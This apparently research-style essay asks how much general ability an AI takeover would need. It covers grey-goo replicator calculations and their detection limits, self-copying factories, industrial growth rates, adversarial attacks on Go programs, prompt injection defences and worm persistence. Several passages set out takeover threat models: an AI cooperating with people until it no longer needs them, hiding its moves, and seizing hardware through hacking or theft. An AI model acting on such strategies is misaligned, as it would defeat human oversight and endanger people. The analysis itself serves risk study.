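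Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, ran a related test in 2025 with a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Nearly 98 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and the web. The model performed noticeably worse when the company left out the data from other robots.

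This is real transfer, because experience with one robot body improved the control of another. But all the robots were doing similar work, moving objects with arms and grippers, and getting better at that wouldn't help with an unrelated task such as arguing a court case. Transfer between similar tasks may still be enough for large-scale construction, since a machine that has learned to handle parts in one factory would probably learn to do so faster in the next.

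### Taking hacking out of the training

In an October 2026 experiment, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make its model Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before releasing the weights for anyone to download. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

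Moonshot then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. In its test, the model receives a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The programs, which include the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), run with the usual defences switched on. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

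The uncut version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version, with the cuts, solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The released version therefore kept about 48 of the roughly 57 percentage points that the uncut version had gained over K3, or five-sixths of the gain. However, the cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent.

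Most of the hacking skill probably came from learning to program. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out how it uses memory, and trying things until one works. Programmers do much the same when they hunt for a bug. Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars fits programming and hacking much better than it fits driving and negotiation. A developer who wants an AI that programs very well but can't hack may have to do much more than remove hacking from its training.

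But the experiment can't show how much of the 81 per cent is due to transfer. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, which had already learned from a huge amount of text and code, and Moonshot removed security material only in later stages of training. K3 itself could solve a third of the tasks. Some security material may also have got past the filter, since discussions of ordinary bugs often explain how an attacker could use them. A stronger test would train several models from scratch, each with a different amount of security material removed, and compare their scores.

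The gap between 33 and 81 per cent is even harder to interpret. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model had far more reinforcement learning than K3, across hundreds of subjects at once, and improved in all of them. This counts against the idea that training a network on one task usually harms its performance on others. It doesn't show which subjects helped with hacking, because Moonshot changed so much at the same time.

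K3's record suggests that skill in one domain does not always carry over to others. The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind leading American models at exploiting software flaws. It linked this to an American official's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the best outputs of one of Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, copying another model's answers may pass on some of its abilities much better than others.

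### Where specialists still lead

Chess remains the clearest case of a specialist's advantage. LeCun said humans are weak at chess because exploring possible continuations takes speed and memory, and the same explanation applies to a language model that reasons in words. Stockfish can examine millions of positions in a second, while a language model may need several sentences to consider one. OpenAI's o3 won a public tournament between general language models in August 2025, but the games contained blunders that no engine would make. General models have improved a lot since then, but they still search slowly when they have to put each move into words.

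Specialisation helps with predicting protein structures for a different reason. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as their leading example because DeepMind designed the network and its training for that one problem. They accept that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but they still expect it to do better if it concentrates on proteins. A general model trained on every biochemistry textbook has not had the same training in predicting the positions of thousands of atoms from a sequence of amino acids.

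Specialists do well in such fields because they can practise many times or learn from plentiful data, and because a computer can score the result. A chess program can play itself millions of times, and biologists had worked out the structures of well over 100,000 proteins before AlphaFold 2 learned from them. (Even in these fields, specialists' lead may depend on familiar conditions, since amateurs have beaten very strong Go programs by playing in unusual ways.) Much of a takeover would involve tasks that offer no comparable practice, data or scoring, as Yudkowsky argued about nanotechnology.

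Hacking is an exception, since a developer can set up unlimited copies of a program to attack and check automatically and immediately whether each attack worked. A dangerous specialist is therefore more plausible in hacking than in diplomacy or military strategy. Moonshot's results suggest that such a specialist would also be a very good programmer. Molecular design may be another exception, to the extent that software can predict how a molecule will behave without laboratory tests.

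A general system can also use the skills of specialists that outperform it. A language-model agent with access to a computer can download Stockfish or run AlphaFold, just as a person can, and it may be able to write a decent chess engine itself. This adds the specialist's skill to its own without the agent having to learn to play chess or predict protein structures. A specialist like Stockfish can't add to its skills this way, because it can't work out which other skills it needs.

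## How much general ability does large-scale physical conversion need?

A specialist that can't learn new skills doesn't need to if its job is to do one thing over and over, and reorganising matter can be such a job. Replicators, which make copies of themselves from the materials around them and may or may not be intelligent, transformed the Earth long before there were people.

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that live by photosynthesis and give off oxygen as waste. They had probably been producing it for hundreds of millions of years before its first lasting rise in the atmosphere, which geologists date to about 2.4 billion years ago. Until then, dissolved iron and volcanic gases absorbed it. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes that lived before it built up. It took roughly another two billion years to approach its present atmospheric level of about 10¹⁸ kg, around 200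 times the mass of all living things.

A process with no intelligence can therefore change a whole planet and harm much of what lives there. But cyanobacteria took far longer than humans have existed to do this, whereas the machine in the thought experiments finishes within a human lifetime.

### From one replicator to a trillion tonnes

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, calculated how much faster an artificial replicator might be. He was studying the "grey goo" scenario that Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which microscopic machines feed on living things and turn them into more machines until nothing is left alive.

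Freitas's smallest plausible replicator has two molecular arms and a simple computer. It contains about 70 million atoms and weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, roughly as much as a billion hydrogen atoms and about as light as an independent living cell can be. Each arm makes a million placements a second, and Freitas allows the machine 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

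He put the carbon in all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg. If machines made largely of diamond-like carbon used up this supply, they would end up weighing about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. The number of doublings needed to get there from a single machine is

**log₂ (1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) ≈ 109**

At 100 seconds each, 109 doublings take about three hours. Freitas's figure is 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours, because he assumes that the parts of a half-built machine can start work before the rest is finished. With 100-second doublings, almost all the growth would come in the last hour, when the machines' total mass would rise from about eight tonnes to more than a trillion tonnes.

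Freitas's biomass figure is probably too high. A 2018 census by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo puts the carbon in living things at about 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg, half his figure. But halving the biomass removes only the last doubling, which saves 100 seconds. The copying time matters much more. If the machines took 15 minutes to copy themselves, as the fastest bacteria do, the same 109 doublings would take 27 hours.

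### Heat and other limits

The three-hour figure depends on copying speed alone. Freitas examined several other limits, and the conversion takes as long as the slowest of them requires:

| Limit | Time for the conversion |
|---|---|
| Copying speed | About 3 hours |
| Collecting enough sulphur | Up to about 5 days |
| Spreading on the wind from one place | About a month |
| Shedding heat, with about 19°C of global warming | About 7 months |
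| Shedding heat, with about 4°C of global warming | About 20 months |

Sulphur appears in the table because the designs Freitas considered contain much more of it than living things do. Waiting for it could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, though a different design might need less sulphur. The month of travel would shrink to 40 minutes if the wind spread the machines from a million evenly spaced sites, but somebody would first have to deliver them there, and the replicators can't arrange that themselves.

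Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. For the whole 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg, this comes to about 10²³ joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth in a week. Half of the building happens in the last doubling. If that doubling lasted 100 seconds, the machines would give off heat more than 3,000 times as fast as sunlight arrives, and would burn or boil their raw material before they could use it.

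The machines would therefore have to slow down so that the planet could radiate the heat into space. In Freitas's seven-month case, they multiply at full speed for less than three hours, until they weigh 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the biomass. The remaining 17 or so doublings take seven months. The 20-month case limits the warming to about 4°C, close to the amount he thought climate scientists would notice at once.

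Both of these times may be too long, even on Freitas's assumptions. They correspond to about 5 × 10²³ joules of heat in the last doubling, or 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter on Earth. Counting only the replicators built in that doubling gives about an eighth as much heat and would shorten the two times to roughly four weeks and ten weeks. On his assumptions, the actual heat released probably lies between these two amounts, because taking apart the leftover matter would also release some.

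### The argument over early warning

Freitas concluded that people who kept watch would detect any of these processes early enough to respond. He recommended continuous infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite and direct sampling of soil, air and sea. Machines that grew slowly enough to give off little heat would need many years, and new growth might replace the biomass they consumed if the share consumed each year stayed below a threshold somewhere between 0.4 and 10 per cent.

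Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the Extropians mailing list, disagreed within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) praised the arithmetic but called the 20-month case absurd, because people would notice the loss of a city long before they noticed four degrees of warming. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high an estimate for the machines, since plants need only 38 and a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try hard to reduce waste heat. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

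In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney considered machines that had spread all over the world before they began to multiply, so that no single place would be conspicuously hot. Finney calculated that their heat output would need only six or seven doublings to rise from a level that would eventually warm the planet by four degrees to one that would eventually bring it to the boiling point of water. At 100 seconds per doubling, that rise would take about ten minutes.

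This calculation is about heat output, and temperature would lag well behind it. By Freitas's figures, warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules. Even at the higher output, the atmosphere would warm by only about a degree every four hours, although places where the machines were feeding would heat up much faster. People would therefore have longer than ten minutes before the planet became unliveable, but the lag also means that global temperature would give a late warning. Satellites that measure infrared radiation directly would probably give an earlier warning.

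In *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem*, Peter McCluskey (2000) pointed out a more serious gap in the heat argument: the machines would not have to convert all the biomass to kill it. They could turn a tenth of the nearby biomass into copies, break up the rest and leave it for later. McCluskey thought this could spread destruction about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit allowed. This seems right, because the limit applies to the energy needed to build, not the energy needed to kill, which may be far smaller.

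McCluskey and Finney both objected that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. People often detect wildfires and invasions early and still suffer badly from them, so a warning is useful only if opponents can then stop the process. Finney also noticed a mismatch between Freitas's defenders, who have machines that inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, and his attackers, which are less energy-efficient than grass.

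### Building one and being one

The machines in this argument are not intelligent. Each has a computer just good enough to run its arms, and has no model of people, money or the electricity supply. A replicator that slows down when it gets too hot needs no more understanding than a thermostat. Machines like these could convert matter on a vast scale without any general ability if someone released them.

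The general ability has to come from whoever designs the self-copying machines. Freitas thought that a machine able to eat every kind of living thing would need a long, deliberate engineering effort and was very unlikely to arise by accident. Drexler came to agree about his own "grey goo" scenario. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines, since systems that can't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler says that nobody therefore has an incentive to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. He compares a sensible molecular factory to a desktop printer.

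Drexler accepts that runaway replicators are physically possible. His argument is about manufacturers who want products, so it is less reassuring about a designer who wants destruction or an AI whose goal would benefit from fast copying. He says the main danger is what people choose to do with powerful technologies.

How broad the designer's knowledge must be depends partly on what material the replicator consumes. Living matter includes wood, fat, shell and bone, and after more than three billion years of evolution no bacterium can digest all of it. A material with a uniform composition is much easier to process. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from simple machines that consumed something like tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt, which is plentiful and widely spread along roads. Such machines would destroy roads but not forests, and the world's asphalt weighs only about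 0.6 per cent as much as its living things.

A specialised design program might be enough to produce machines that convert only a few materials, if people specified the task and tested the results. Designing machines that convert many materials would require extensive knowledge of biology, chemistry and engineering, and Bensinger would expect a system with that knowledge to be a general reasoner. In either case, the program would need real-world test results to determine whether its machines worked.

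Even a system that consumed every living thing would fall far short of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which uses up the whole planet. Rock contains hardly any usable energy. Freitas found that solar-powered replicators made from common minerals and spread over all the Earth's land would take about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere. By then they would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, processing the Earth's entire mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kg with the sunlight that reaches the planet would take about 100 million years.

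To finish sooner, a machine would need another source of energy, such as fusion or solar collectors in space. It would also have to change its methods as it moved from forests to surface rock to the hot interior. A replicator with one fixed method would stop when it ran out of what it was built to use, unless evolution or a designer changed it.

### Factories that make factories

Ordinary industry already converts rock into materials and machines on a large scale. Mines, steelworks, power stations and machine shops together make all the equipment they need. Engineers describe this kind of self-sufficiency in terms of closure, the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that a production system can supply itself.

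High closure greatly increases what a given amount of outside help can produce. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, give the rule as

**output per unit of outside supply = 1 ÷ (1 − closure)**

A factory with 90 per cent closure imports one tonne of parts for every ten tonnes of new factory, and one with 99 per cent closure imports one tonne for every hundred. But even the second factory can't make a complete copy of itself without the imported 1 per cent, so an extremely productive system can still depend entirely on outside suppliers.

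Some engineers regard this dependence as a safety measure. Drexler gives the example of a blacksmith's tools, which can make another set only when a blacksmith uses them. Freitas and Merkle describe designs that deliberately lack something they need, such as a component that only people can supply. Other designs receive every instruction from outside and stop when the signal stops. An AI that gained control of either kind of system could supply the instructions itself, but would still lack the missing component.

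In the summer of 1980, a group of engineers and scientists convened by NASA at the University of Santa Clara in California studied self-copying factories. One team designed a factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tonnes of machinery would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts and build a second factory in about a year. The team did not aim for complete closure, so Earth would keep sending a small share of the parts, such as precision electronics, which are light and very hard to make.

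If every factory built another each year, one factory would become more than a million in 20 years. But if each new square factory has to stand beside an old one, those in the middle have no free sides left after a few rounds, and only those at the edge can build. Freitas and Merkle quote a formula for one such layout, in which the number of factories after n rounds is 2n² − 6n + 8. This gives 16 factories after four rounds, the same as doubling, but only 688 after 20.

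Starting new clusters far away restores the faster growth for a while. Dandelions need only wind to do this. Starting a new factory cluster requires finding a site with ore and sunlight, transporting another 100-tonne seed there and linking it to the rest. Separate specialised systems could handle the surveying, transport and manufacturing.

### The people behind the machines

On Earth, people supply most of what industry needs but cannot produce for itself. The most advanced computer chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Power stations need fuel, spare parts and crews who can repair a transformer after a storm. Critics of takeover scenarios often argue that an AI therefore could not simply get rid of humanity, because it would need people to keep its computers running.

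This is a good argument against expecting a sudden attack by an AI that has no robots. To replace people, the AI would need machines for every step from mining silicon to final assembly, and building those machines would take years of human work. Some critics conclude that an AI would do better to cooperate with people, who will work for money or for a cause and are still far more capable than robots at most physical jobs.

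But an AI can cooperate for as long as it needs people and then stop. It might help design useful robots, wait while companies build millions of them, and periodically check whether it still needed people. Dependence on people would then delay a catastrophe without preventing it, though the delay might be long enough to matter.

Staying in operation also takes much less than expanding. Suppose an AI ran in a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries, and 5 per cent of its processors failed each year with nobody to replace them. After ten years it would still have about 60 per cent of them, and it could keep running for a long time if nothing else broke. But it couldn't convert the world's matter without the whole chain of suppliers, and that chain would have to grow.

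Running that chain seems to be the part of large-scale conversion that needs the most general ability. Much of the daily work is routine enough for specialised systems, but they can fail under distribution shift, when they face situations unlike those they were trained on. An automated mine that handles one body of ore well may break into wet clay, or a robot's gripper may slip because a supplier has changed the coating on a bolt.

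Fast growth makes this worse. If industry doubles every year, half of factories are always less than a year old, and many are in places where nobody has built one before. People deal with such surprises now. Without people, some other part of the system would have to detect the problem, find its cause, and retrain or replace the program concerned. Drexler's development services might do this, but only if they were collectively general.

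### Robots and laboratories in 2026

Nearly all the robots now in factories are specialised. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9 per cent in 2025 to five million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

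The number of robots is growing steadily, at 9 per cent a year, and so doubles about every eight years. At that rate, five million robots would take around 74 years to become three billion, somewhat fewer than the number of people now at work. If the number doubled every year, the same increase would take a little over nine years.

Humanoid robots are closer to general-purpose workers, because they can in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports the federation's first count, which covers 2025 sales for industrial and professional use. Many buyers were research institutes or companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were among the most eager customers, and were testing between a few robots and a few dozen in each plant.

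Sales have since risen fast, but sources seem to disagree about how fast. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry report that attributes 97 per cent of the world's shipments in the first half of 2026 to China. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a total barely half as large for the same six months. The two counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid, and the federation's own definition excludes consumer and military models. On any of these figures, humanoids are still very few compared with the five million industrial robots, and a shipped robot is not necessarily doing useful work.

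A system that designs new machines or materials needs laboratories to test them. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robot arms and specialised software to try to make 58 inorganic compounds in 17 days, and its builders reported that it had made 41 of them. Other chemists then argued that the software's analysis of many of the measurements was wrong. The robots could run a long series of experiments without help, but interpreting the results required more knowledge of chemistry than was built into the software.

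Developers have since put general models in charge of such equipment. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working through a robotic laboratory, had cut the cost of a standard method of making proteins by 40 per cent over several rounds of experiments. The model designed the experiments and the laboratory's machines ran them, while people still prepared the supplies. Like most human laboratories, this one combined specialised equipment with a general planner.

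### How fast automated industry could double

If machines could do all the physical work, industry might grow much faster than it does now. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how much faster in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With robots and computer chips in place of workers, Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow when it makes all its own inputs.

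A fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without any new science, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today's economy grows slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. An economy that could build its own workers could put nearly all of its output into growth. If it reinvested only half, it would still double every 20 months.

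Robots make up a small part of the cost. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces one worker paid $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. In the model, even a tenfold increase in the price of robots and chips hardly changes the growth rate.

Starting from today's economy would be slower, because robots and the machine tools that make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and then two years to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. If people gave up fossil fuels, doubling times would be closer to two years than one.

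Binder assumes AI that can do any work human minds can do, so his estimate can't show that specialised systems would be enough. But his figures suggest that industrial growth doesn't require fully general AI. The growing economy consists mostly of construction, machining and assembly, and Binder says its growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters. He also thinks a few tasks that machines can't do would not delay growth for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before there were too few workers.

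This may be too optimistic about specialised systems, because the one task in twenty left to people is likely to be dealing with surprises. Twenty times as many factories would have at least twenty times as many faults, and people retrained from office jobs might not be much use at fixing them. While people did that work, the machine economy would depend on them completely, however small their share of it became.

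In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought expect the doubling time to keep falling. They divide an "industrial explosion" into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build more of themselves without human labour, and finally manufacturers learn to place individual atoms precisely. They also discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits on natural resources that might prevent this.

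The case for such short times rests on a comparison with living things. On that basis, *the industrial explosion*, Forethought's written version on LessWrong, treats days or weeks as the shortest plausible doubling time for robot populations. One commenter called this "systematically too slow", arguing that a superintelligence might do better than evolution and could use engineered organisms to build ordinary mines and factories.

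Living things are uncertain evidence either way. They show that matter can copy itself in days, but an insect grows from food that other organisms have made, and it doesn't have to build a chip factory. A robot industry that began with ore would have to include everything in Binder's tables. The third phase avoids much of this by returning to something like Freitas's replicators, so it depends on technology that nobody has built.

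Heat would eventually limit factories just as it limits replicators. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) estimates that machinery could release at most about 10¹⁵ watts without ruining the climate, and calls this figure fairly liberal. Humanity used 1.2 × 10¹³ watts in 1998. Six or seven doublings would reach that limit, which would take six or seven years at Binder's fastest rate once industry was fully automated. Solar power would postpone the limit, since sunlight mostly turns into heat anyway. If the industry's controllers didn't need a liveable climate, it could grow well past the limit, until the machines themselves began to overheat.

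## How much general ability does it take to withstand human opponents?

Factories that doubled every year would alarm people long before they overheated the planet, and some would try to stop them. The main argument that only a general system could survive this opposition is that opponents look for a machine's weaknesses and attack those, so its weakest skill may matter more than its strongest.

Suppose people have ten ways to attack a machine. It would defeat nine of them 99 per cent of the time, but the tenth only 10 per cent of the time. If people picked a method at random, the machine would survive about 90 per cent of attacks. If they knew which method worked best and used it, the machine would survive only 10 per cent. Being fairly good at everything may not be enough either. A machine that defeated each method 95 per cent of the time would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving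 all ten in turn.

A participant in the early online debate about optimisation power made a similar point. They proposed putting two agents with incompatible goals in the same world and giving the higher score to whichever reliably got its way. In a complex and uncertain world, the winner would need skill in many domains, because nobody could program it in advance for everything it would meet. They added that narrow intelligence might be enough for tasks that didn't bring the agent into conflict with anyone. Someone else objected that such contests might not produce a ranking, since A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

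The argument also leaves out the machine's ability to choose where it competes. A hacking program can keep the contest on computer networks, where many countermeasures would also hurt the people who use them. Opponents must also find a weakness before they can exploit it, and the best evidence on how hard that is comes from Go.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo had learned much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

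Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

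Training a new adversary against the patched program exposed a more serious fault. Go players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting that makes it much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

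Yet the adversary plays Go badly. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs. This is the circle the objector had in mind, and no single score for playing strength could predict all three results. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the same trick without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games on a public server.

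KataGo's failure is a case of distribution shift. It learned from games between copies of itself, which probably contained few rings of this kind because neither copy was trying to build them. An opponent can deliberately create unfamiliar conditions, which an automated mine meets by chance. If a program misjudges one position in a million, ordinary players may never see the mistake, but an adversary that has found the position can set it up in every game.

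The experiment gives mixed evidence about specialised systems. KataGo lost even though its opponent kept to the rules of Go, and opponents outside a game could unplug the computer. But the winning program was also specialised, and it was weaker than KataGo at Go in general. A narrow machine might likewise defeat people by finding a weakness in them. Finding one would be much harder, because the winning program trained against an opponent that never changed, while people who kept losing in the same way would notice and do something else.

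### Attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The second was to run nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third was to build a program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness.

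Each defence was then put up against newly trained attackers. Search here means roughly how many positions the defender examined before each move, and KataGo needs only about 64 to be superhuman:

| Defence | Defender's search | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
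| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Training the attackers often took little computing power. The one that won 81 per cent of its games used less than 5 per cent as much as the defender, although it won only 4 per cent when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. The differences between them are slight to a human player, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them all. The programs learned to stop the versions they had seen without learning what those versions had in common.

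Defending against any fixed attack was easy. The original adversary never beat the version of KataGo trained on its method, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program secure. The defences still failed because the attackers kept learning after the defenders had stopped. So a specialised machine would need to keep learning throughout a long conflict, and even then it could learn only about attacks within its own domain.

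### Do general systems share the weakness?

General systems also have trouble with opponents who adapt. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the web pages and emails that a language-model agent reads while it works. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences against this by rewording an attack until it gets through. If developers train a detector on the new wordings, the attacker can reword the attack again, and so "always moves last". The most robust defences restricted where an agent could get the information it acted on, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

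General models make some mistakes in Go that resemble KataGo's. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language-based Go agent could tell when a move leaves a group one step from capture. The agent did worse with larger groups. It also judged pairs of positions in which the same move made this threat in one but, because of a change elsewhere on the board, not in the other. It got both right in only 14.6 per cent of pairs. *TsuGO* (2026) examined general models' wrong answers to problems about whether a group can survive. Often a model never considered the right sequence of moves, settled for a weak one, or lost track of which stones were on the board. But these models play Go poorly, so we can infer little from their errors about how a general system would hold up against opponents at something it does well.

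A general system has more ways to recover. Someone could warn it about the ring attack in a sentence, whereas KataGo can't take advice. It could also read about the attack, notice that it kept losing in the same way, and refuse to build rings. This advantage matters most in a long conflict, since a system that loses its power supply in the first attack can't learn from it.

### Surviving without understanding

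A computer worm can withstand people for years without understanding anything. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day its copies generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm copied itself, but it relied on its human makers to adapt it. When security companies began registering the addresses before the makers could, the makers released a version that generated 50,000 a day. They eventually stopped updating it, but copies survived for years on machines that nobody had cleaned.

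Bacteria adapt without anyone's help, because their copies vary. Suppose one cell in 100 million happens to resist a certain drug. An infection of ten billion cells would contain about 100 resistant ones, which would survive the treatment and multiply. Doctors can respond by giving two drugs at once. If resistance to the second drug is equally rare and independent of resistance to the first, only one cell in 10¹⁶ resists both, and the chance that the infection contains such a cell is about one in a million. Random variation often overcomes one new obstacle at a time but rarely overcomes several at once.

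Australia's rabbits survived a deliberate attack in this way. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within several years the surviving rabbits had become more resistant and milder strains of the virus had spread. Smallpox had infected humans for thousands of years, but it had no other host and never evolved to evade the vaccine, and a worldwide vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977.

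A system with no general ability can therefore persist if it has many copies, spreads widely and varies, and if people are unwilling to do everything needed to remove it. The paperclip maximiser also has to keep its goal. Suppose that some copies of a paperclip-making replicator stopped making paperclips, and so completed ten doublings in the time the other copies took for nine. After a hundred of the faster doublings, they would outnumber the copies that still made paperclips by about a thousand to one. Designers could use error correction to keep the copies identical, but the copies would then lose the variation that helps bacteria and rabbits survive.

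*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, discusses "digital vermin", programs that would keep spreading between computers and use up the processing power that a rogue AI needed. They would not have to understand the AI, but they would have to break into computers and modify themselves to suit each new environment. Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete with a very capable AI, which might adapt faster. A built-in off switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the AI might also find the switch.

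### Fast programs and a five-second pause

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 involved specialised systems that were much faster than people. An investment company's program was selling 75,000 contracts tied to the American stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold faster when trading volume rose, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the first program sell faster. At its lowest that afternoon, the Dow Jones share index was down about 9 per cent on the day.

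An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of their losses within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in individual shares made at absurd prices.

No trader could have kept up with these programs, but the exchange could stop everyone from trading and undo the results afterwards, and the programs could affect neither decision. It also helped that the rule for the pause had been written in advance, because five seconds is too short for people to discuss what to do. The crash is a clear example of people stopping very fast systems by acting outside the domain in which those systems were fast. It doesn't test how well a specialised system could defend itself, because the programs weren't trying to resist anyone.

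### Playing with fewer pieces

Games in which the stronger player gives up material offer a rough idea of how far skill could make up for an AI's lack of physical resources. In one of the Go games, the expert who had learned the ring attack gave the bot nine extra stones at the start and still won. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would win almost every game against any opponent. Knowing an opponent's blind spot can therefore outweigh a large handicap.

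Chess engines have no such trick to use against people and have to rely on playing better. Three matches against grandmasters, whose approximate ratings are in brackets, show how much that is worth:

| Match | Engine's handicap | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka v. Jaan Ehlvest (2600), 2007 | A pawn | About 45 minutes | Engine won 5½–2½ |
| Komodo v. Hikaru Nakamura (2790), 2016 | A pawn or a similar disadvantage | About 45 minutes | Engine won 2½–1½ |
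| Komodo v. David Smerdon (2500), 2020 | A knight | About 15 minutes | Engine lost 1–5 |

The rating system converts a difference in strength into an expected share of the points:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))**

where d is how many points higher the opponent is rated. Komodo scored one point out of six against Smerdon, which is what the formula predicts for a player rated 280 points lower. On an equal board Komodo was perhaps 900 points stronger, so the missing knight cost it nearly 1,200 points. This is a rough figure, since six games are very few and engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

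The value of a handicap also depends on how often the weaker player makes mistakes. Developers trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, specially for handicap games. These have since beaten grandmasters in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, despite starting without a knight. An engine that is behind needs complicated positions in which a hurried human will go wrong. With more time, people make fewer errors and the extra piece counts for more. An AI would similarly gain most from its skill in a crisis that left people no time to think.

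Chess is nevertheless a poor model of conflict. Both players see the whole board and take turns, and neither can call in allies. An AI in a rented data centre is worse off than a player without a knight, because its opponents own the hardware and can shut it down. In other ways it is better off, since, unlike a chess player, it might hide its moves or take over its opponents' resources by hacking, theft or payment.

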